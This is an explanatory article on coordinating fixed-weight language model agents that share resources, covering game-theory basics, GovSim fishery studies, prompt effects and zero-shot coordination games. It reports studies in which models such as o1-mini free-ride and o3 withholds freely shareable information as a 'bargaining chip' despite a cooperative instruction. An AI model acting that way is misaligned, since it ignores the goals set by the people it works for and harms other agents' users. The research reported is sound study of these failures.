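# Coordinating several language model agents at the moment of decision, without retraining them

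## The setting: fixed models whose actions affect one another

Coordinating language model agents at the moment of decision means steering several of them toward a good joint result while their weights, the parameters they learned in training, stay fixed. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads a text, called its context, and then takes an action, such as sending a message or calling a software tool. The context includes instructions, history, messages from other agents and the results of earlier tool calls. With the weights fixed, a method can change the group's behaviour only through the context, the choice among the actions an agent drafts, or the rules around the group. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes that perhaps none of the agents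 intended.

Suppose five agents share a tool, such as a search service, that can handle 20 requests per round, or four from each agent. Each agent has its own task and finishes sooner the more requests it sends, so sending a fifth or sixth looks sensible to each of them. If all five send six, 30 requests arrive and the service slows down for everyone, including any agent for which four would have been enough. *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) simulates a tool of this size, with a payoff that rises with an agent's own requests and falls with its equal share of the overload. Retries can make the overload worse, because an agent whose request fails sends it again, which adds to the load and causes more failures. The paper warns that a group retrying against a rate limit can lock itself out entirely.

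Something similar has already happened outside simulations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of the sites offline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure for a team sharing a daily pool of API credits (prepaid calls to an outside service) and for grid-management agents sharing a reservoir or transmission line. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents played households with surplus electricity by day and a shortage at night, all drawing on one renewable reserve. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply running, and no instruction mentioned preserving the reserve. They overdrew it, although moderate use would have sustained it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*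 (2026) defines the failure as one in which individually rational demands add up to more than the capacity C and performance collapses, even though another allocation would fit within C and still get the work done. For the search service, four requests per agent is such an allocation.

### One decision point

Each round, each of the five agents goes through the same sequence.

1. The agent reads its context: its task, its instructions, a note that the last round carried 26 requests, perhaps a message from another agent.
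2. It drafts one or more candidate actions, for example "send 3", "send 5" and "send 8".
3. A selector picks one. The selector may be the same model, a second model or a formula. Many agents skip this step and act on their only draft.
4. The surrounding software carries out the chosen action, and the requests go to the tool.
5. The shared state changes. Queues grow or shrink, errors come back, budgets run down, and some of this enters every agent's next context.

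Each agent sees only part of the shared state at step 1, and because all five agents act in the same round, none sees what the others are about to do. The result at step 5 depends on all five actions together, so an agent that sent three requests and found a long queue cannot tell from the queue alone which of the others caused it.

A designer who cannot change the weights can still intervene in five places, including the instructions and the context. The instructions can ask for restraint ("send no more than four"). The context can provide better information about the other agents through last round's total, a forecast, or a channel for messages. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed communication, memory and reasoning in turn, and found that losing communication hurt coordination most for both models tested, while the effect of memory depended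 on the model. The agents had used messages to decide what to do together, who should act, and when.

The designer can also change the candidates. A selector cannot choose a moderate action if every draft is greedy, so Mumcu and Yilmaz allow for a few fixed options alongside the model's own drafts. The scoring rule can also include predicted overload as well as the agent's own progress, with a social weight that sets the balance between them. Finally, the designer can add agreements around the group, such as a contract with fines for heavy users or a mediator that acts on the agents' behalf. These agreements change what an action leads to without changing the sequence of steps.

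### What training would need, and the borderline cases

Training changes the model instead. Fine-tuning a single agent takes access to its weights, examples or a reward for good behaviour, and computing time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by rewarding what they do in repeated interaction. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a version in which every model is trainable, all act in the same episodes, and one joint reward updates them all. Two small models trained together to write a short and a long summary of the same post reached 94.5% on the study's normalised score, against 22.3% for an untrained pair that exchanged drafts once. However, the score counted length ratios and transition words, which training can target directly. Practice runs take up most of the training time, according to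 Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The clearest public example in that survey, Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm with up to 100 sub-agents, comes from a single company. Five agents with five owners are much harder to train together. Some may run on closed models whose weights only the vendor can change, the owners would have to agree on a reward while competing for the same 20 requests, and shared episodes could expose private tasks. Each owner could train alone, but then every agent learns while the others are changing too, and Liu and colleagues note that such independent learning is not guaranteed to reach stable behaviour. Even if it does, the agents may act selfishly. *CoopEval* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that independent optimisation in one-shot dilemmas tends toward selfish play.

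Some methods are borderline cases because the acting models are frozen but a search has tuned something around them beforehand, usually a prompt. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) ran teams on practice tasks, scored the final output, and used an optimiser to rewrite the agents' instructions one agent at a time. Compared with the default prompts, results ranged from a gain of 24 percentage points to a loss of 16, and larger teams were harder to improve. *CEPO* (2026) tunes a shared coordinator prompt separately from the prompts that tell each agent how to do its part. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), a sender describes an object to a receiver in one message, and a single bit of reward records whether the receiver picked the right object.

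The tuned part can also be a small model. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a controller with 7 billion parameters that directs larger models it cannot retrain, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each problem, the controller writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker model, gives it an instruction and lists which earlier answers it may read. The controller averaged 77.3 over seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single worker.

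All of these borderline methods assume that the team has one score to raise. This is reasonable inside one company's product, but not for a search service with five customers, where the difficulty is that each customer has a separate score.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two small games

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sort the research by the four elements of a game: the players, the strategies open to them, the payoffs, and the information each player has. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. Designers of deployed systems cannot observe payoffs directly, so they approximate them with rules of thumb or a second model's judgement. Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object to this measure because it does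 not reflect how payoffs are distributed, so the outcome with the highest total can still impose an extreme sacrifice on one agent.

An agent's best response is the action that pays it most, given what the others do. If every agent is playing a best response to the rest, the set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, with e for the equilibrium strategies, e₋ᵢ for those of everyone except agent i, and uᵢ for that agent's payoff,

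uᵢ(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, e₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative strategy sᵢ. Hao and colleagues also use the shortfall from this condition as a measure: an agent's deviation gain is the most it could add to its payoff by changing its own strategy alone, and at an equilibrium it is zero for everyone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. With only two users of the search service, and illustrative payoffs (the first agent's number comes first), it looks like this:

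| | Second holds back | Second sends more |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First sends more** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent holds back, the first gets 4 by sending more and 3 by holding back. If the second sends more, the first gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. Sending more is the best response either way, and the same is true for the second agent, so both send more and get 1 each. That is the only Nash equilibrium, and moving from it to mutual restraint would be a Pareto improvement. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it because it requires only that no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Mumcu and Yilmaz derive the same result for the larger group: when agents count only their own payoffs and each bears a small enough share of the overload penalty, every agent demands the maximum at equilibrium.

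Xu and colleagues separate two motives that can produce a dilemma. Greed is the gain from sending more while the other holds back (4 instead of 3). Fear is the loss from holding back while the other sends more (0 instead of 1). The table contains both, so reassuring an agent that the other will hold back is not enough, because this removes the fear but not the greed.

In a coordination problem the agents want the same result but have to settle on matching actions. Two agents that must exchange data in a common file format are an example:

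| | Second uses JSON | Second uses CSV |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses JSON** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First uses CSV** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the same payoffs to two people who want to dine together and can choose between two restaurants. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the payoffs favour neither. A message or an established custom is enough to settle the choice, since neither person has a reason to mislead the other or to go elsewhere afterwards. A message would achieve little in the dilemma, where an agent that has promised restraint still gains by sending more.

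Real cases mix the two. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a phone call drops and each person would rather the other rang back, but both would rather pay for the call than not talk. Two agents whose requests have just collided are in a similar position when each decides whether to retry first. *Draining the Energy Commons* treats the overuse of the shared electricity reserve as a failure of coordination because restraint was compatible with each agent's own longer-term supply, though over a single night the situation may look more like a dilemma.

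### Three kinds of claim

A guarantee is a statement about the group's result that follows from stated assumptions. Research on these methods has produced some guarantees and many measured success rates, and readers can easily confuse evidence for one kind of claim with evidence for another.

A claim about incentives describes what an agent would gain by acting differently. For example, Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that once the shared tool is overloaded, an agent that gives enough weight to the group's welfare gains nothing by asking for more. The proof takes the payoff formula as given. Applying it to a language model also requires assuming that the model chooses the best option under that formula, which it may not do if it misjudges the load or drafts poor candidates.

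Play converges when it approaches an equilibrium over time. A game can have one or more equilibria without play converging to any of them. In the file-format game, if one agent starts with JSON and the other with CSV, and each then keeps switching to whatever the other used last, they will swap formats and mismatch forever, even though each is playing a best response to what it last saw. Even when play does converge, the outcome can be bad for both agents, as in the dilemma above, where agents that converge will converge on 1, 1.

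A claim about measured frequency reports how often something happened in tests. If a group of agents completes 100 independent episodes without an overload, its true failure rate could still be close to 3%. This figure comes from the rule of three, given in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002). After n independent trials with no event, the upper 95% confidence bound on the event's probability is approximately 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives the rule by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. For n = 100, p is 2.95%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

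The bound requires the trials to be independent. The simulated episodes in Mumcu and Yilmaz last 20 steps, and at each step the agents respond to the load they saw earlier, so 20 quiet steps in one episode count as far fewer than 20 independent trials. The bound also covers only the conditions of the test, so if one of the five owners switches to a different model, the count starts again from zero.

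## Asking agents to cooperate: instructions, roles and framing

The cheapest way to change what a group of agents does is to write something into their prompts. Given its context, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the agent's action is a sample from that distribution:

aᵢ ~ π( · | contextᵢ )

Here π is the fixed model and aᵢ is the action of agent i. Adding an instruction shifts these probabilities but does not rule any action out. Suppose the instruction "send no more than four requests" cuts the chance that an agent sends too many in a round from 60% to 5%. If the five agents sharing the search service err independently, at least one still exceeds its share in about 23% of rounds (1 − 0.95⁵). The excess requests go through unless the surrounding software also checks each action.

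Prompts that aim at cooperation take several forms. For the search service they might read:

- A goal: "Maximise the number of tasks the whole group completes."
- A prosocial role: "You are a considerate colleague, and the other agents are your friends."
- "What if everyone did this?": "If everyone sends more than four requests, the service will slow down."
- Attention to others: "Before you decide, think about what the other four agents will do."

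An agent given a goal knows what to count but must work out which actions serve the group. An agent given a role must infer how such a character would use a search service. The "what if everyone" prompt, which moral philosophers call universalisation, links a single action to what would happen if everyone took it. Attention to others gives the agent no aim, so an agent that expects the rest to send six requests each may hold back or may hurry to send its own first.

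### GovSim and the "what if everyone" prompt

Much of the evidence on such prompts comes from one simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the catches happen at once and become public, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining stock doubles, up to the cap of 100, and if it ever falls below 5 the fishery is gone. Two other scenarios, sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. With h(t) for the stock in month t, the largest total catch that does not shrink it is

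f(t) = max { x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) },

which is half the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The instructions explained the rules and deliberately encouraged neither restraint nor greed.

A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o achieved this in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the 15 models never did. Among the more successful models, removing conversation raised overuse by 22%.

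Piatti and colleagues then added one line to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone takes more than f(t), the resource will shrink next month. Among cases that had not already lasted the full year, average survival rose by four months and the total catch by 29 units. The line included the value of f(t), which the researchers had calculated for the agents. Because they compared the whole line with no line, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the moral idea and how much from the number. Two other results suggest that the number helped. When the models had to choose a harvest on their own, none picked a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, and the models that calculated the threshold accurately in a separate test also made the resource last longer. A designer who wants to copy the line therefore needs to know the safe limit, which for the search service means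 knowing both its capacity and how many agents share it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per setting. These are the average months survived for some of their models:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
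| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The line helped models of middling ability most. Llama-2-13B did not benefit from it, and the strongest models survived without it. It still helped GPT-4o, which had been fishing well below the limit, raise its efficiency from 59% to 97% of the maximum.

Newer versions have replaced all of these models, but the problem persists. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without letting the agents talk. With ordinary prompting, the resource lasted just over three of the 12 rounds on average. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where an agent that cannot meet its need of seven units per round drops out permanently. Even when there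 were enough fish for everyone, only 52.5% of the groups without the power to make laws finished without any agent starving. In a similar game with four agents, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that agents with equal power kept the pool near capacity, while greater inequality of power brought earlier and more frequent collapse.

### Roles, relations and attention to the others

Prosocial framing can be as short as a few lines about how the agents regard one another. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added such lines to GovSim prompts for four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The lines described how favourably the agents saw each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. Groups of three in which all relations were friendly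 scored better than groups in which all were hostile, by a clear margin in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Few designers would tell their agents to be enemies, so the more useful comparison is with no social line at all. In groups of five, adding a friendly line barely changed GPT-4.1's score, produced large gains for Llama in several arrangements, and brought both gains and losses for the other two models. Telling the agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a designer cannot assume that a bland social sentence is harmless.

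Friendliness can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues had three open-weight models debate multiple-choice questions, and examined those on which the models initially disagreed. When the researchers described the agents in the prompt as resistant to one another's opinions, 11.2% of these questions ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, compared with 32.0% when they described the agents as receptive.

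Sharing a resource often takes more than goodwill, because the agents may need to do different things. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, isolated this need with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, see each other's guesses or know how many of them there are, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and everyone guesses 5, the sum is 50. If everyone then moves to 6, the sum is 60. A group that keeps adjusting in step will swing between these two sums forever, so some agents have to guess higher than others to reach 55.

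Riedl ran 600 games under three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a persona, and a persona plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With the third prompt, the agents settled into distinct, lasting roles and the group's behaviour became much more stable, but success rates were similar in all three conditions. The third prompt's effect on organisation appeared with GPT-4.1, Llama-70B and Gemini. The small Llama-8B largely failed, and a Qwen model fell into what Riedl calls paralysis when it was unclear how to coordinate.

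Yuan and colleagues give a mathematical reason why identical agents find it hard to diverge. Suppose two agents must each take a different one of K targets. With the same model, prompt and inputs, both sample from one distribution p. They pick the same target with probability Σ pₖ², which is never less than 1/K, so they succeed with probability at most 1 − 1/K. Clearing eight targets in four steps without a collision therefore has a probability of at most

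7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

This bound holds for every model and every wording, as long as the two agents have the same context and sample independently. The agents can beat it only if their prompts differ.

Agents with different names also need instructions on how to use them. When Yuan and colleagues called one agent Leader and the other Follower and turned off random sampling, the pair never finished the task, because the labels did not assign targets to either agent. Under the instruction that worked, each agent first judges whether the roles already divide the work, then whether each target calls for everyone at once, one agent, or several in turn. It then takes the part that its role indicates. Pairs with this instruction completed 99.3% of the episodes in which they had to split up, compared with 40.7% for pairs with the same labels and ordinary prompting.

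In GovSim, the same instruction kept the resource going for about ten of the 12 rounds. When agents were told to predict one another and respond to the prediction, the resource lasted just under four rounds, barely longer than with the plain prompt. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The main results come from one model, so it is not yet known how well the ten-round figure carries over to others.

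### Reasoning models and the public good

GovSim agents take from a common pool. In a public goods game they pay into one, which makes the temptation easy to measure. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. An agent i that contributes cᵢ receives

πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (c₁ + … + c_N) / N,

where N is the number of agents in its group. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it, so keeping everything pays best whatever the others do. If all contribute everything, however, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. At the start of each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could spend extra tokens on rewarding or punishing each other and a group without this option.

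The study counted an agent as free-riding in a round if it contributed five tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. Neither it nor the other three conventional models ever free-rode. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. One o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

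The title overstates the results. The reasoning model o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high each come from a single run. The tests date from January to March 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced all of these reasoning models. The prompts also set no goal, selfish or cooperative, so the models were left to choose their own aim. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether o1-mini would have ignored a request to contribute.

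### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents are told to cooperate and lose nothing by helping. Ten agents work for 20 rounds on tasks that each need four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agent has each piece. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its copy. Every prompt includes the instruction "Maximize the system's overall revenue. Cooperate with the other agents to achieve this ..."

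The best policy is for each agent to ask for what it needs, send what others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. Because a request leads to a finished task only in the following round, ten agents with two open tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks, and a scripted version of this policy completed 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, o3-mini 50%, o3 17% and GPT-4.1-mini 6%. Across the eight models, general ability, measured by ratings on a public leaderboard, had almost no correlation with the result (r = 0.16).

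An agent can fail in this game because it will not help or because it plays badly. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it understood the task. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26% in the first setup and 86% in the second. A keyword search of the agents' private notes found language about withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The game gave agents nothing to bargain for, but o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip" in one note.

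The evidence is less convincing for o3-mini, which the study also lists among the models that withhold. In the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests, and its notes hardly ever mention leverage. Its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling only when the software began making requests on everyone's behalf. The model may have struggled to handle so many automatic requests, in which case the test isolates willingness to help less cleanly than intended.

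The study tried three remedies: spelling out the best policy in the prompt, paying the sender 10% of a task's value for each piece shared, and hiding the scoreboard of other agents' revenue along with public messages and the agent's own past notes. The changes in completed tasks were as follows:

| Model | Policy spelled out | Payment for sharing | Scoreboard hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
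| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The spelled-out policy told o3 to send information to agents that asked, yet the share of requests it answered went from 60% to 57%. Its output rose because it submitted more of its finished tasks. Payment raised the share to 69% and nearly tripled output, but o3 still reached only about half of the ceiling. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but the study shows that a capable model can understand a cooperative goal, have no selfish reason to ignore it, and still not carry it out.

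### Wording, language and horizon

Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change how agents behave. Rehm's agents could pass laws for their fishery, including laws that expelled a member to reduce demand. In one test, Rehm fixed the state of the lake and a law expelling one named agent, and varied only a short note at the end of the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone and the law named the voter, 34% voted for their own removal without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. When there was plenty of fish and a removal would save nobody, the notes made little difference.

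Changing how a choice is presented can matter as much as giving agents notes about what to care about. In a second test, a law that expelled an agent passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would take effect only in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two thirds of the voters in the deferred case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so a failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the difference.

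The scenario used to present a problem also affects whether agents cooperate. Curvo and colleagues recast the fishery as a mathematically equivalent problem in which rubbish piles up in a shared house and the agents must make a personal sacrifice to clear it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B agents, whose fisheries had collapsed within two months, lasted all 12 months in the house. They sometimes discussed a rota, which they never did when fishing, perhaps because sharing out chores is more common in training text about households than in text about fishermen.

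Translating the prompts into Japanese made less difference. DeepSeek-V3 again lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed after one. Total catch changed more than survival time, falling from 119 to 86 tons for DeepSeek-V3 and rising from 71 to 87 for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence for or against an effect of language, because there were so few runs and no native speaker had checked the machine translation.

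The effect of game length also varied by model. In the experiment where helping carried no penalty, o3 completed 15% of the possible tasks over 10 rounds and 27% over 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 77% to 87%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 66% to 41%. A prompt that works in short episodes may therefore have different effects in an agent that runs all day.

### How much weight an instruction can bear

Instructions are easier to use than any other method. One can be a single sentence, and an owner can read and change it in a minute. Any model will accept an instruction, but the results above show that its effect may differ from model to model, so the owner needs to test it again after changing models. If one company runs all five agents, a prompt that states the safe limit and the exact policy is a sensible place to start.

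The more serious objection is that an instruction applies only to the agents that receive it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch almost halved. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to show restraint, but a group may not have time for this. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which fishes sustainably, with GPT-4o-mini, which does not. One GPT-4o-mini among five agents did no lasting harm. With two, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three the lake collapsed in the first month, because the first harvest comes before any conversation. The search service with five owners has the same problem. An owner who writes "finish as fast as possible" gains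 from the restraint of the other four, and none of them can tell what the others' prompts contain unless their developers have agreed on shared principles beforehand.

It is much less clear whether instructions also become less effective as models reason more about payoffs. The free-riding of o1-mini and the bargaining of o3 suggest that they do, and Rehm cites further reports, including *CoopEval*, of stronger models cooperating less in social dilemmas. But in Rehm's own experiment with the fishery that could not feed everyone, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of groups that reached the end without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups did so by shrinking their membership, though, which is not cooperation in the usual sense. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. To settle the question, a study would need to give one model the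 same cooperative instruction in a standard dilemma with reasoning switched on and then off, and none of them did this.

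## Shared principles for agents that have never met

These shared principles can be as short as a few sentences in every agent's prompt. Developers will probably find it easiest to agree on them for coordination problems, where the agents lack only a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate once both know it. For example, when all cars drive on the right, drivers avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going.

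Zero-shot coordination means acting well with a separately developed partner without prior communication or joint practice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video of two Waymo cars stuck at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. The same caution works well with assertive human drivers. Because an agent can succeed with one kind of partner and fail with another, researchers distinguish self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, from cross-play, in which its partners are different or independently produced.

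### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues examine the problem most closely in a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who share every gain and loss. Alice sees a randomly chosen animal, a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal, or bail, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob then either guesses, which scores +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails for 0.5 points.

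If the two had agreed that "light on" means cat, they would earn 10 every time. The opposite convention would work just as well, so neither player can deduce which one the other has in mind. Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it. If he guesses, signalling pays on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

When conventions match half the time, q is ½ and signalling scores 0 on average. Removing the wall always scores −5 + 10 = 5, whatever Bob believes about lights, and signalling beats it only if q is above ¾. Bob should guess from the light only if q is above 0.525. If he has no idea what the light means, he should therefore bail for 0.5, and if Alice expects this, she would do better to bail herself for 1. For players who have never met, removing the wall is the best plan. Some pairs also do much worse than the signalling average of 0, since two agents with fixed,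 opposite conventions lose 10 in every game.

### What the models did

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be scored with independent partners and asked them to play accordingly. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of the light, then decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "light on = dog" was the natural convention and guessed wrong, without ever considering bailing.

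To measure such habits, the researchers put each model in the same position 100 times. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so even a partner who knew them well could not have used the light to tell which animal it was. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best plan in both roles.

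The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This could have justified signalling, because a model that consistently sees the same convention as natural can rely on its copy to do the same. GPT-5.2 started signalling and removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, but it turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave the copy no information.

Greater capability did not reliably help, and neither did more reasoning. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at its low reasoning setting and 0.9 at high. Among newer models, the share of cases in which Alice removed the wall changed as follows:

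| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol still did far worse than the older GPT-5.2.

Capable models look better in a different set-up. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a model with fixed weights writes a program to play for it, tests the program by having it play with a copy of itself, and revises it. The model is told to make the program work well with independently written partners. The method was tested on two harder cooperative games, a kitchen simulation called Overcooked V2 and a card game called Yokai. In the kitchen, programs from separate runs of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 129 and 202 points together, depending on the layout, while the best earlier method scored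 between 6 and 112. More capable models wrote better programs.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely removes the wall, can therefore coordinate well when it has time to experiment. The games differ too, since some of the kitchens let partners settle on a convention during play, while Cat and Dog ends after two moves. Time to experiment is also not enough if the experiments reward the wrong thing. When Hayler and colleagues had five older models write Cat and Dog programs in a single attempt, the programs averaged an almost perfect 9.75 points with themselves but −0.51 with programs from other models, so a developer who tested only in self-play would have missed the problem.

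### A definition in every prompt

Alice and Bob already share one payoff, so asking them to cooperate, as in the previous section, would add little. Hayler and colleagues instead propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that independent developers agree on and put in every agent's prompt. The text does not mention any particular game.

Their handwritten version tells an agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The two checks are whether a different but equivalent signalling convention could replace the one in use, and whether the players could swap the roles the plan gives them. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first check because "on means dog" would work equally well. Removing the wall passes because it doesn't depend on a code.

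The researchers also had a program search for a definition automatically:

1. GPT-5.4 writes five short starting definitions.
2. The program picks one from the current front-runners, meaning those that no other definition matches or beats in both of two training games. GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewrites one of its points, or occasionally starts afresh.
3. Grok 4.1 Fast writes a set of game-playing programs without seeing any definition. A second model acts as critic and revises each program until it complies with the new definition.
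4. The revised programs play one another in one of the games. If they do better than programs revised under the parent definition, the new one goes through a larger test in both games and stays if it is among the front-runners.
5. After 20 rounds, the program returns the front-runner with the best average score.

The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. Its instructions are to "prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved on the handwritten version when Grok 4.1 Fast chose its moves directly, although the search had used only programs. For programs written by other models, the gains were modest and appeared only when different models played together.

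The main test of the handwritten definition covers nine small games and counts failures, which are episodes with a joint payoff at or below a low threshold. Counting failures reveals what an average can hide, since a pair that always earns 8 has the same average as one that earns 10 in 80% of games and nothing in the rest. These are the failure rates without and then with the definition:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
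|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Similar signalling game over ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same with scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi, signalling with cards | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge, crossing in turn | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel, passing at a one-lane gap | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
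| Matrix Game, choosing a row and column that pay | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers, matching levers with scrambled labels | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

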